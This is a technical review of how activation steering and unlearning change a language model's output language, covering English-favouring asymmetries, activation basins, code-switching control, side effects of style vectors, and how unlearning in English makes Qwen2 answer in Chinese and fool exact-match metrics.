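English was the easier target in all eight settings. Part of the gap in the Chinese experiments may come from the measure, which counts Chinese characters. A garbled answer in Latin letters contains none, so it can count as English if it isn't too repetitive, while a garbled answer can count as Chinese only if it is in Chinese characters. The Spanish experiments use a language classifier instead and still show a clear gap, so the measure probably doesn't explain all of it.

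When Srivastav steered between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage. This is evidence that the asymmetry arises because English has a special position in these models, rather than from some general feature of steering. But Srivastav tested that pair only in the two smallest models.

Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, found a similar asymmetry with a different method. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell two languages apart, then made the smallest change that would bring the classifier's score up to a chosen threshold $b$:

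$$\theta = \frac{b - w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Here $w$ is the classifier's direction and $w\cdot h$ is the current score. Activations further below the threshold get a larger push, and those already past it get none. The setting that worked best overall required the classifier to assign the target language a probability above 99.999999%, so even the smallest push that reaches the threshold moves the activation well past the classifier's decision boundary.

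The goal was to make eight models write the last sentence of a short story in a different language from the rest, without instructing them to. The method could steer all eight into English. But it could steer EuroLLM 9B out of English only into Spanish, and Gemma 3 1B was also hard to steer out of English. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that English may take up more of the activation space than other languages. They also point out that a classifier can separate two languages along a direction that the model doesn't use when it writes. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the result, because EuroLLM and Gemma were also the two models on which a simple difference between averages worked better overall.

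### Whether the meaning survives

Changing the language can change the content too. One of Srivastav's Chinese prompts was a news sentence about the Nobel committee's attempts to reach Bob Dylan. Without steering, Qwen 3.5 2B answered in Chinese, disputing the story but correctly stating that Dylan had won the 2016 prize in literature. Steered toward English at layer 18 with a strength of 2, it wrote that "Bob Dylan was never awarded the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature". Measured by language alone, this setting was among the most effective in the study, with a Chinese share of only 0.3%.

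To check meaning more broadly, Srivastav used BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of their words' vector representations. Steered answers averaged 0.864 against the same model's unsteered answers. Because two sentences that differ only by a "not" can score highly, Srivastav also had a language model judge 800 pairs of answers without labels showing which was steered. Its ratings correlated only moderately with BERTScore (0.67).

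The group that best preserved meaning was the successful outputs from Qwen 3.5 2B steered from Chinese to English. There were only 18 of these answers, and they averaged 3.22 out of 4 for preserved meaning. The judge found the facts preserved in 13 of them (72.2%) and a contradiction in two (11.1%). Across the wider set, strong or badly placed pushes often changed the meaning along with the language.

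A test with right and wrong answers is easier to interpret. Srivastav steered the same model from English to Chinese as it answered 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
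| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under moderate steering, most of the drop in accuracy came from answers in the wrong format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering. This suggests that the model could still reason in Chinese, although the 26 questions without valid answers may have been harder. The difference between moderate steering and a plain instruction was not statistically significant. Under strong steering, every response contained Chinese but none contained a usable answer, so strong steering would have looked completely successful if only the output language had been measured.

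In a separate comparison, an instruction alone produced Chinese in 83% of cases, steering alone in 90%, and both together in 95%. Steering seems to strengthen the instruction's effect, but the 40-token outputs are too short to show whether a steered model keeps to its new language over several paragraphs.

### Where strong steering breaks the model

Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and steering direction at every layer, with strengths of up to 30. In all 20, a strong enough push in the late layers made the output break down. The failure typically began about three quarters of the way through the network. The text became more repetitive and, in 19 cases, less varied. The last layer was clearly worse than its neighbours in only 12 cases, so the problem isn't confined to that layer.

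*CLaS-Bench* found almost the reverse. Late layers tolerated strong steering, while steering early layers produced incoherent text. The results probably differ because the two studies measure strength differently. The benchmark adds a vector of fixed length at whichever layer it steers. Activations usually grow longer as they pass through a model, so that vector is relatively smaller in late layers. Srivastav instead uses a multiple of the distance between the two languages at that layer, which may be much larger near the end.

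Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that activations have a length of 10 at an early layer and 50 at a late one, and that the two languages are 2 apart at the early layer and 20 apart at the late one. A push of fixed length 5 is half the length of the early activation but only a tenth of the late one. Under Srivastav's formula, a strength of 5 means a push of 10 at the early layer, as long as the activation itself, and a push of 100 at the late layer, twice as long as the activation. To compare pushes fairly, Srivastav also reports the size of the change relative to the original activation:

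$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Many successful settings had a modest $\rho$, and larger values more often produced broken text. The effect of a strength of 5 in one study is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another.

### How a smooth push produces an abrupt switch

As steering strength gradually increases, the output often stays in one language and then switches all at once. One reason is that models are robust to small changes in their activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where a small change hardly affects the output, with boundaries where it has a large effect. These regions became better defined as training progressed and in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe the same pattern along a path from one text's activation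 to another's, with almost no downstream change for most of the way and then a sudden change in the output.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for regions like these that correspond to languages. A basin is a region of activation space whose points later layers pull together. To find basins, they take a real activation $x$ and draw a circle through it, centred on the origin:

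$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length one, and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it, such as the part of an English-to-Chinese steering vector at right angles to $x$. The circle passes through the activation itself at $\theta = 0$ and turns toward $u$ as $\theta$ grows. Every point on the circle has the same length, so the probe changes only the activation's direction.

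They then pass each point on the circle through a few layers, $f$, and measure how fast the result moves as the angle changes:

$$\text{speed}(\theta) = \left\lVert \frac{d}{d\theta} f(\gamma(\theta)) \right\rVert$$

The layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. A basin appears as a dip in speed, and the peak between two dips is the barrier between two basins.

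For languages, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the activations of Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek at layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. They replaced the circle with a sphere that turns toward Chinese in one direction and toward Greek in the other, and followed it through layers 16 to 19. The resulting maps show three basins. Each activation lay in the basin of its own language. The English basin was by far the largest, and Chinese and Greek shared the remaining space.

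A larger English basin would help explain why steering toward English is easier, since a wider range of pushes would end up inside it. But the evidence for its size is weak. The published maps start from only two documents per language, and each shows a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions. The basins' relative sizes could differ in another slice, or with languages closer to English.

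The basins correspond to the language the model writes in. Finlayson and colleagues moved activations along the English–Chinese circle and recorded the most probable next token at each angle. They had removed all the earlier text except its opening marker, so the model couldn't pick up the language from context. The most probable token was English in one basin and Chinese in the other.

The flower example from the previous section shows how a basin sharpens a switch. Before the label takes effect, the activation's second coordinate, $y$, is −0.5, which favours the English word. Suppose that steering adds $\alpha$ to $y$. Ignoring all other words, the probability of the Chinese one is

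$$p(\text{花}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2y}}, \qquad y = -0.5+\alpha$$

Now suppose later layers replace $y$ with $2\tanh(4y)$, which pulls it toward one of two stable values. This function is close to −2 when $y$ is clearly negative, close to 2 when $y$ is clearly positive, and steep in between.

| Push $\alpha$ | $y$ | 花 without basins | 花 with basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 26.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 45.0% | 17.9% |
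| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 55.0% | 82.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 97.9% |

Raising the push from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 64 percentage points to the probability of the Chinese word with basins, compared with ten without them. Two other steps make the switch even more abrupt. If the model always picks the most probable token, as in Srivastav's experiments, its choice flips completely at a push of 0.5, with or without basins. And once the model has produced one word in the new language, more words in that language become likely, as at the confusion points.

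Some of Srivastav's outputs show a push that was only just strong enough to change the language. With steering at layer 12, the model began a reply about Dylan in Chinese, gave the name in Chinese characters and then in Latin letters in brackets, and continued in English. The name in Latin letters may have been where English and Chinese were most evenly matched. Another reply, steered from Spanish to English, begins "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy".

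Steering only the first token toward a language does not always make the model answer in that language. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) asked Mistral 7B Instruct in English for two types of desert and steered only the first token toward Italian. The model wrote "Due", Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". When they steered every token at the same strength, the model gave a proper Italian answer. At four times that strength, it wrote Italian words that made no sense together.

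If steering works by moving activations between basins, a push can fail by falling short of the target basin or overshooting it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing a separate strength for each token. Their method finds the deepest dip in speed in the direction of Chinese and moves the activation there. If the activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin, the method leaves it unchanged. They compared this method with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows the script of the most probable next token after steering. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

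| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web pages: Chinese | Other web pages: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen for each token from the basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The gain over a well-tuned fixed strength is small on Wikipedia and somewhat larger on other pages, which were not used to tune that strength. Even the best possible strength leaves some tokens in English, mainly because the model is partway through an English word.

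The improvement is consistent with the basin account but doesn't establish it, because adjusting the strength can help for other reasons. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues trained small components called gates to set the strength from the current activation, without locating any basins (*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, 2026). The gates also did better than a constant strength across a range of languages and behaviours. Finlayson and colleagues measured only the next token, so it is unclear how much their method would improve a whole answer.

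### Steering against unwanted switches

The same directions can hold a model to the right language. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, average a model's activations over translated sentences in each language and subtract the average over all languages, so that what the sentences have in common cancels out. This leaves a vector $r$ for each language. When a user writes in one language and asks for an answer in another, they push toward the requested language and away from the language of the prompt:

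$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{target}}-r_{\text{source}}}{\lVert r_{\text{target}}-r_{\text{source}}\rVert}$$

They steered at every layer. On MultiQ, a set of simple questions, they wrote prompts in seven languages other than English and asked for each answer in a different language from the prompt. Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate on the line-level language test from 33.1% to 93.7%, Qwen 2.5 7B's from 58.0% to 88.1%, and Gemma 2 2B's from 35.7% to 76.1%.

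The share of correct answers from Llama also rose, from 16.6% to 25.4%. The test accepts only correct answers in the requested language, so this rise doesn't show that steering made the model more knowledgeable. When the answer was supposed to be in the language of the prompt, where Llama already did well, steering slightly reduced Llama's language score, from 94.5% to 93.8%, and its accuracy, from 64.4% to 61.3%. An earlier steering method reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

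On a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points in any of the five languages tested. But the model only had to name the correct option, so this test could not detect damage to longer text. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked in German to name, in French, the star nearest to Earth. The unsteered model answered in German with Proxima Centauri. The steered model answered in French with the Sun, which is correct, but its sentence was ungrammatical.

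Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, used a simpler method and ran into more serious trouble. They take the first principal component of activations from translated sentences as the language direction, $v$. In the last two layers, they then rescale each activation's position along it:

$$h' = h + s\,\big((h-\bar{h})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

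Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The intervention multiplies the activation's offset from $\bar{h}$ by $1+s$, so a coefficient $s$ of −1 is ordinary ablation. The best coefficients for Llama 3.2 1B were between −3.5 and −5, the largest magnitude tested. At −5, an activation ends up four times as far from the average as it started, on the opposite side.

The formula does this to English activations as well as foreign ones, so it alone doesn't explain why the model switches to English. The model may fall back to English when its language signal becomes unusable, as it seemed to do under Srivastav's ablation, or the direction may represent more than language. For English and Hindi in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best coefficient was positive (+5), and Goncharov and colleagues suspect that the main component there reflects something other than language.

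The test used the openings of TED talks, with the second half of each translated into another language. Llama 3.2 1B continued 500 of these texts for each language pair, and the results were scored with the Code-Switching Index, which is close to zero for text in one language. Depending on the coefficient, steering reduced the index from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese, from 0.62 to between 0.11 and 0.23 for Spanish, and from 0.59 to 0.01 or 0.02 for Russian. However, a text that changes to Spanish halfway through should arguably continue in Spanish. The experiment therefore shows that steering can override the language of a prompt, which isn't quite the same as stopping a model from switching when the prompt gives it no reason to.

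Small changes to the coefficient could also turn fluent text into repetition. One steered continuation of a text in English and Russian contained no Russian, but it just repeated "first year of the first year of the first year". The index cannot detect this failure, because a repeated English phrase is still in a single language. With the strongest steering, the Russian set scored 0.01, lower than the 0.02 for unsteered continuations of ordinary English text.

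## Why steering toward something else can change the language

A steering vector for a trait, topic or style sometimes changes the output language, though it isn't meant to. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of this. Such a study would compare how often a model switches languages when it is steered toward something unrelated to language, when it is steered with random vectors of the same size, and when it isn't steered. The existing evidence comes from experiments on other questions. It is largely anecdotal, so it can suggest causes but not establish them.

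### Two experiments that recorded the output language

The clearest case comes from work on slang. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B that were active more often when a word was slang than when it was literal. For example, "fire" is slang in praise of a film but literal in an account of a blaze. They kept only the features that ranked in the top 100 in each of English, Hebrew and Russian, which left nine at layer 9 and ten at layer 20. Steering with these features made the model's writing more formal or more informal, including in six languages not used to select them.

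The researchers steered in nine languages at six strengths between −150 and 100. About 90% of the completions stayed in the right language. Most of the others were in English, and switches were more common with positive strengths, which push toward informality. The strongest negative setting was 1.5 times as large as the strongest positive one, so it should have caused the most switches if only the size of the push mattered. But the 10% switching rate is not in itself language drift, because Gemma may switch in some of these languages without steering.

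Steering can also leave the output language almost unchanged, even when the vector comes from a comparison between languages. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to help Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve more problems in Thai, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese. They boosted features that are more active when the models solve the same problems in English or Spanish.

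The plain difference between English and Korean activations would be a language vector, so the researchers selected features that were the most active at some point in a successful English solution but never in the failed Korean solutions to the same problems. They then discarded the most common half of these, which they took to reflect general writing patterns. Steering at layer 20 on every generated token changed the share of reasoning in the target language by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings. It had some effect on the answers, raising Gemma's accuracy on a set of Korean mathematics problems from 49.2% to 52.4%, although that is only ten more problems out of 311.

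### Three possible mechanisms

One possibility is that the steering vector has a component along a language direction, so steering toward informality, for example, would also steer the model slightly toward English.

Another explanation is general damage. A large push in any direction can take activations outside the range that later layers normally handle, and the wrong language is then one symptom. Strong steering can have effects unrelated to its target. For example, when *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a model to obey an instruction to avoid the past tense, the model wrote in the future tense and told the user what they had "long since stopped" doing rather than answering the question.

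Lastly, the steering vector may not point toward any language, but it may weaken the signal that keeps the output in the prompt's language, or stop later layers from using that signal. The model then falls back to its default language, as Srivastav suggested for ablation at the last layer. Normalisation can weaken the signal even if the vector has no component along the language direction. Suppose that an activation has a length of 50 and a language coordinate of 5, or 10% of its length. A push of 48 at right angles to both the activation and the language direction leaves the coordinate at 5 but increases the length to √(50² + 48²) = 69.3. After the model rescales the activation, the language coordinate is only 7.2% of its length.

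These mechanisms predict different results in four tests:

| Test | Overlap | General damage | Lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check which language the model switches to | The one the vector points toward | Varies, often with broken text | The model's default, usually English |
| Replace the vector with a random one of the same size | Few switches | About as many switches | As many if the push drowns the signal, few if the vector blocks it specifically |
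| Remove the vector's language component | Switching stops | Switching continues | Switching continues |
| Add a push toward the prompt's language | Language returns | Text stays broken | Language returns |

Removing the language component from the steering vector is the most useful test for overlap, because it changes little else about the vector. The slang results don't distinguish overlap from a lost language signal, since either could explain the switches to English. The different results at positive and negative strengths are evidence only against damage that depends purely on the size of the steering.

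### How much overlap is enough

Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ moves an activation along a language direction $d$ by

$$\text{shift} = \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $d$. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles.

If a style vector has length 8 and a cosine of 0.2 with the direction from English to Chinese, adding it at strength 6 moves an activation by 8 × 6 = 48 in total and by 48 × 0.2 = 9.6 toward Chinese. If English activations average −5 along this direction and Chinese ones average 5, the average English activation moves to 4.6, almost the Chinese average. This happens even though the two vectors are about 78 degrees apart and so look nearly unrelated. A cosine of 0.104 would be enough to reach the midpoint between the two averages.

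The effect also depends on whether the vector is added or subtracted. Adding the same vector would push Chinese text further into Chinese, which might do no harm, while subtracting it would push Chinese text toward English. An experimenter who tested only Chinese prompts at positive strengths could miss the problem.

Overlap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, the squares of a vector's cosines with all the axes add up to 1, so they average 1/2,048. A random direction therefore has a typical cosine of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022, with a language direction. A push of 48 in a random direction typically moves the language coordinate by only about 1.

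Some real style vectors overlap very little with language vectors. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compared a vector for short answers with the average of the language vectors in four Llama and Qwen models. The cosine similarity was close to zero in most layers and slightly positive in late ones. It was higher for languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length.

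Kang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward short answers with a push of length 6 at layer 14. Even if the cosine between the short-answer vector and the language vector were 0.1, this would move the activations only 0.6 along the language vector. To change the language deliberately, they used a push of length 4, although they applied it at layer 6, where activations are usually shorter.

A low cosine is reassuring only if $d$ is a direction that the model uses to choose its output language. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two directions in Gemma 2 2B that each distinguished questions about real things from questions about invented ones almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Since many different directions can separate the same two groups, the overlap calculation needs a language direction that changes the output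 language when used for steering.

A very small push can change a model's output if its direction is right. In the same model, Galeone and colleagues used a push of 0.6% of the activation's length to remove the code formatting around JSON, a common data format, in every test query. The formatting always appeared at strengths below 2.5 and never above 3.5. If the switch between languages is also abrupt, as the basin experiments suggest, a vector could seem harmless at one strength and change the language at a slightly higher one.

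### How the contrast texts put language into a vector

When researchers subtract one set of texts' average activation from another's, the resulting vector keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, whether or not they intended it. If a share $p_A$ of the first set is in Chinese and a share $p_B$ of the second, and all the rest is in English, then roughly

$$v = b + (p_A-p_B)(\mu_{\text{Chinese}}-\mu_{\text{English}})$$

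where $b$ is the intended behaviour and each $\mu$ is the average activation for a language.

If 16 of every 100 examples of the style were in Chinese and all the counterexamples were in English, the difference of 16 percentage points would add a language component of 1.6, because the two languages are 10 apart. The style vector above, with a length of 8 and a cosine of 0.2, has the same language component. Steering at a strength of 6 would therefore cover 9.6 of the 10 units between the languages.

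A vector meant to steer the topic can also change the language if the examples used to compute it differ in both. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) uses one vector for topic, such as "love" minus "hate", and another for language, such as "Dutch" minus "English". If the sentences about love had been in Dutch and those about hate in English, a single subtraction would have produced the sum of the two vectors.

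Differences in region are less obvious. As a baseline for its own method, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) steers Microsoft's Phi-4 toward the values of particular countries, at layer 32 with a strength of 1.5. In its example, one prompt asks for an answer from someone who is from a named country and holds a certain value, and the other asks for an answer from someone with the opposite values. Only the first prompt names a country, so the two differ in country as well as in value.

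Language models represent information about culture. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a linear classifier used Gemma 2 9B's activations to identify which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from, with an F1 score of 53.2% against 4.5% by chance. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that culture vectors built from English prompts also made answers to prompts in other languages more local, which suggests that culture and language can be separated. A vector for Japan may well still contain some information about the Japanese language, although neither paper shows that this changes the output language.

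Even a vector computed from texts in a single language can seem to point toward another language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B. This axis is the difference between the model's activations when it answers as its usual self and when it plays a role such as an elder or a shaman. They built a separate axis for each of 31 languages, using only text in that language. They then applied the Jacobian lens, which estimates how much a direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write each token.

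At layer 32, the ten highest-ranked tokens at the role-playing end included the Chinese word for "eternal" in 27 of the 31 languages. On the English axis, they also included the Chinese words for "forever" and "astonishing". On the axis built from Chinese prompts, the top tokens instead included English words such as "really", "funny" and "guys". Steering toward role-play may therefore also steer the model toward a different language, perhaps because certain styles are associated with certain languages in its training data.

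That reading comes from the vector, not from text the model wrote, and such readings are noisy. The German word *Erotische* ("erotic") also appeared at the role-playing end in 28 languages. When Yoo and colleagues applied the ordinary logit lens to the axes, they found nothing interpretable in any language.

A vector that succeeds at its intended task may still contain such components. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Some of the differences between them must come from the prompts, and testing only the behaviour wouldn't detect those differences.

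### Removing the language component

The simplest remedy is to match the contrast texts. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs one dilemma with two possible responses and describes the values in neutral words, without naming a country. Anything the two sides share, including their language, cancels out when the researchers subtract one side's internal representations from the other's.

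In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors by comparing metaphors, idioms and other figures of speech with literal image captions in the same language. Vectors built in one language also worked in others. Across 408 combinations of models, languages and figures of speech, the vectors raised the share of figurative continuations from 12.1% to 20.4%. In one example, a vector built from Chinese irony made an English continuation ironic but left it in English. Liu and colleagues caution that the vectors may also reflect genre, register and wording, since metaphors and image captions differ in more than figurativeness.

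If the texts are hard to match, researchers can project the language direction out of the finished vector:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot d)\,d$$

Here $d$ has length one. Removing the language component of 1.6 from the example's style vector shortens the vector only from 8 to 7.84, but it reduces the shift along the language direction from 9.6 to zero. The projection must apply to the steering vector and not to the model's activations, because removing the language direction from the activations can itself cause a switch.

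Removing one language direction from a steering vector may not be enough to stop it from changing the language, because a model represents language along many directions. Kang and colleagues found that vectors leading from English to different languages were very similar in early layers, with cosines of about 0.6 to 1, and diverged later. Removing the English-to-Chinese direction in an early layer should therefore also remove much of the English-to-Spanish direction, but doing so in a late layer might leave most of the English-to-Spanish direction in place. Even removing 100 directions from a random vector in 2,048 dimensions would shorten it by only about 2.5%.

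The greater risk is that some of the behaviour lies along the removed directions. Liu and colleagues' results show how much this can weaken steering, although the component they removed was not a language direction. From each language's vector for a figure of speech, they projected out the part it shared with the average of the other languages' vectors, then restored the original length. The remainder worked less well than the full vector in all 24 combinations of model and language. For Qwen3-8B in English, the share of figurative continuations fell from 21.9% with the full vector to 8.6% with the remainder, below the 10.2% without steering. In Chinese it fell only from 28.0% to 24.2%. A vector for a style closely tied to one language, such as Japanese honorifics, could lose much of its effect in the same way.

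Projection also removes overlap only at the layer where researchers apply it. Later layers can still turn the remaining push into a change of language, and too large a push will do damage even without a language component. Researchers can instead add a separate push back toward the right language, but Goncharov and colleagues found that this needs careful tuning.

### Whether benchmarks of side effects check the language

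Tests of steering seldom seem to treat the output language as a possible side effect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steer three models to change one behaviour and measure what happens to others, using 18 datasets in nine categories. The categories include hallucination, bias, reasoning and political views, but not output language. To summarise the side effects, they use the typical size of the change:

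$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2}$$

$P$ is the set of datasets outside the target category, and $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$.

A change of language could affect this score only indirectly. The benchmark marks some multiple-choice answers by searching the output for the right option, so a model that explained its reasoning in Chinese and then gave the correct letter would lose no points. Adding a language test might not help much. If the share of answers in the right language fell by 10 points while 15 other scores stayed the same, entanglement would be only √(0.1²/16), or 2.5 points, so the language result would need to appear separately.

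SteeringSafety's standard setting does include a more general safeguard. It compares the probabilities of the first answer token with and without steering on ordinary instructions, and rejects a steering configuration if the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeds 0.1. Suppose steering moves a share $q$ of the probability to foreign tokens that previously had almost none. Measured from the unsteered distribution, the divergence is −ln(1 − $q$), which reaches 0.1 when $q$ is 9.5%. A configuration that started nearly one answer in ten in the wrong language could therefore pass. The safeguard also can't detect a switch that happens later in the answer.

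Even researchers who use a language detector to score language steering don't always use it to score other kinds of steering. Kang and colleagues, for example, scored steering toward short answers only on length and relevance. They instructed the model that judged relevance to ignore the response's language, so a relevant answer in the wrong language could get full marks.

Broader criteria can also miss a change of language. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, define a specific intervention as one that has little effect on unrelated behaviour, but for language models they judge this mainly by whether general capabilities decline. A model that gives equally good answers in another language would pass. Similarly, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that steering a model's grammatical tense sometimes changed the topic of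 the sentence completely, and none of the paper's four main metrics captured this.

The choice of prompts can also hide switches. SteeringSafety's datasets are in English, the language that models most often fall back to and the hardest to steer them away from. Most of the switches that Kialy and colleagues recorded were from other languages into English, so a benchmark with only English prompts could not have detected them.

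## Why unlearning English answers produces Chinese or Spanish ones

The evidence on accidental switching is firmer for unlearning than for steering, because Hwang and colleagues measured the output language and ran several controls. They invented 40 people and gave each seven attributes, such as a birthday, a religion and a hobby. The dataset has one question and answer about each attribute in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean), for a total of 1,400 pairs. The answers follow fixed templates. In English, for example, the answer about education is always "This person graduated from" followed by a type of school.

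The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B on all 1,400 pairs until both models reproduced the answers almost perfectly. Matching an answer word for word requires using the right language, so neither model was switching languages at this stage. They then trained the models to forget some of the people, using only the English pairs. The scores on the facts to be forgotten are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the models had to forget just two people, or 14 answers per language.

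### Training a model to forget

The simpler of the two objectives is gradient ascent:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p(a\mid q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is its memorised answer, and $p(a\mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Training changes the weights to minimise $L$. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the same quantity with a minus sign in front, so removing the sign trains the model to forget the answer instead of learning it. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability however unlikely the answer has become. The factor $\lambda$, which the researchers varied from 0.2 to 1, sets how strongly training lowers it.

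Gradient difference adds the ordinary learning objective for English answers about everyone else, which should stop the damage from spreading:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p(a\mid q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log p(a\mid q)\big]$$

Neither objective gives the model anything to answer in place of the forgotten facts.

After this training, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese whatever the language of the question. These are the N-Mix scores with gradient difference at full strength, where 0 means that every answer is in the language of its question and 100 that none is:

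| Language of the question | Qwen2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 0.46 |
| German | 100 | 0.89 |
| Russian | 100 | 0 |
| Korean | 95.71 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0 | 0 |

Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B in five languages. The model scored 99.14 for English questions, which it tended to answer in Spanish. It scored 9.36 for German questions and below 1 for Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Llama 2 scored 3.72 for English questions on the same data.

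Weak unlearning was enough to make both models switch languages on English questions. At $\lambda$ = 0.2, Qwen2 already scored 100 and Llama 3.1 scored 99. The strength mattered only where there was room for more switching. With gradient ascent, Qwen2's score for Korean questions rose from 68.57 at the weakest setting to 96.79 at the strongest, and Llama 3.1's score for German questions rose from 1.15 to 9.36.

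The models also switched languages far beyond the facts they had to forget. Each language has 280 questions, and Qwen2's Korean scores at every strength are multiples of 1/280, so the scores seem to cover all 40 people. When asked in Korean where Rick Thomas was born, a fact it was supposed to keep, Qwen2 correctly answered Mexico, but in Chinese.

### How the switch misleads standard tests

Researchers usually measure forgetting by comparing a model's answer with the memorised one. Exact match counts the answers that are identical to it. ROUGE-L, a more lenient score, measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. A Chinese answer shares no words with a memorised English one, so it scores zero on both, even if it gives the fact correctly.

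Hwang and colleagues therefore also gave each answer to GPT-4o mini, with instructions to judge only whether it contained the required information, in any language. For Qwen2 after gradient difference, the two methods give very different pictures:

| Language of the question | To forget: exact match | To forget: judge | To keep: exact match | To keep: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
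| German | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 0% | 92% |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 1% | 94% |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 86% | 94% |

According to the judge, Qwen2 still answered 43% of the English questions about the two people correctly, and 90% of those about the others. By exact match, it seemed to have completely forgotten the two people and lost everything it knew about the others. Llama 2, which barely switched languages, got the same two scores from the judge. Qwen2 had apparently forgotten about as much as Llama 2 and was just answering in another language.

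The 43% is a rough figure, since it probably stands for six answers out of 14. Some of those six may be lucky guesses. The profiles have only two genders, three religions and three levels of education, so a model that picked at random from the lists of attributes would be right about 20% of the time.

The same error can distort estimates of how far forgetting spreads between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) concludes that forgetting stays mostly in the language used for unlearning. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that it often spreads between closely related languages but can weaken greatly across languages and scripts. Exact match would put Qwen2 at the far end of this range, because unlearning in English would appear to erase the facts in German, Russian and Korean too. The judge shows that much of this apparent spread was the model answering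 in a different language.

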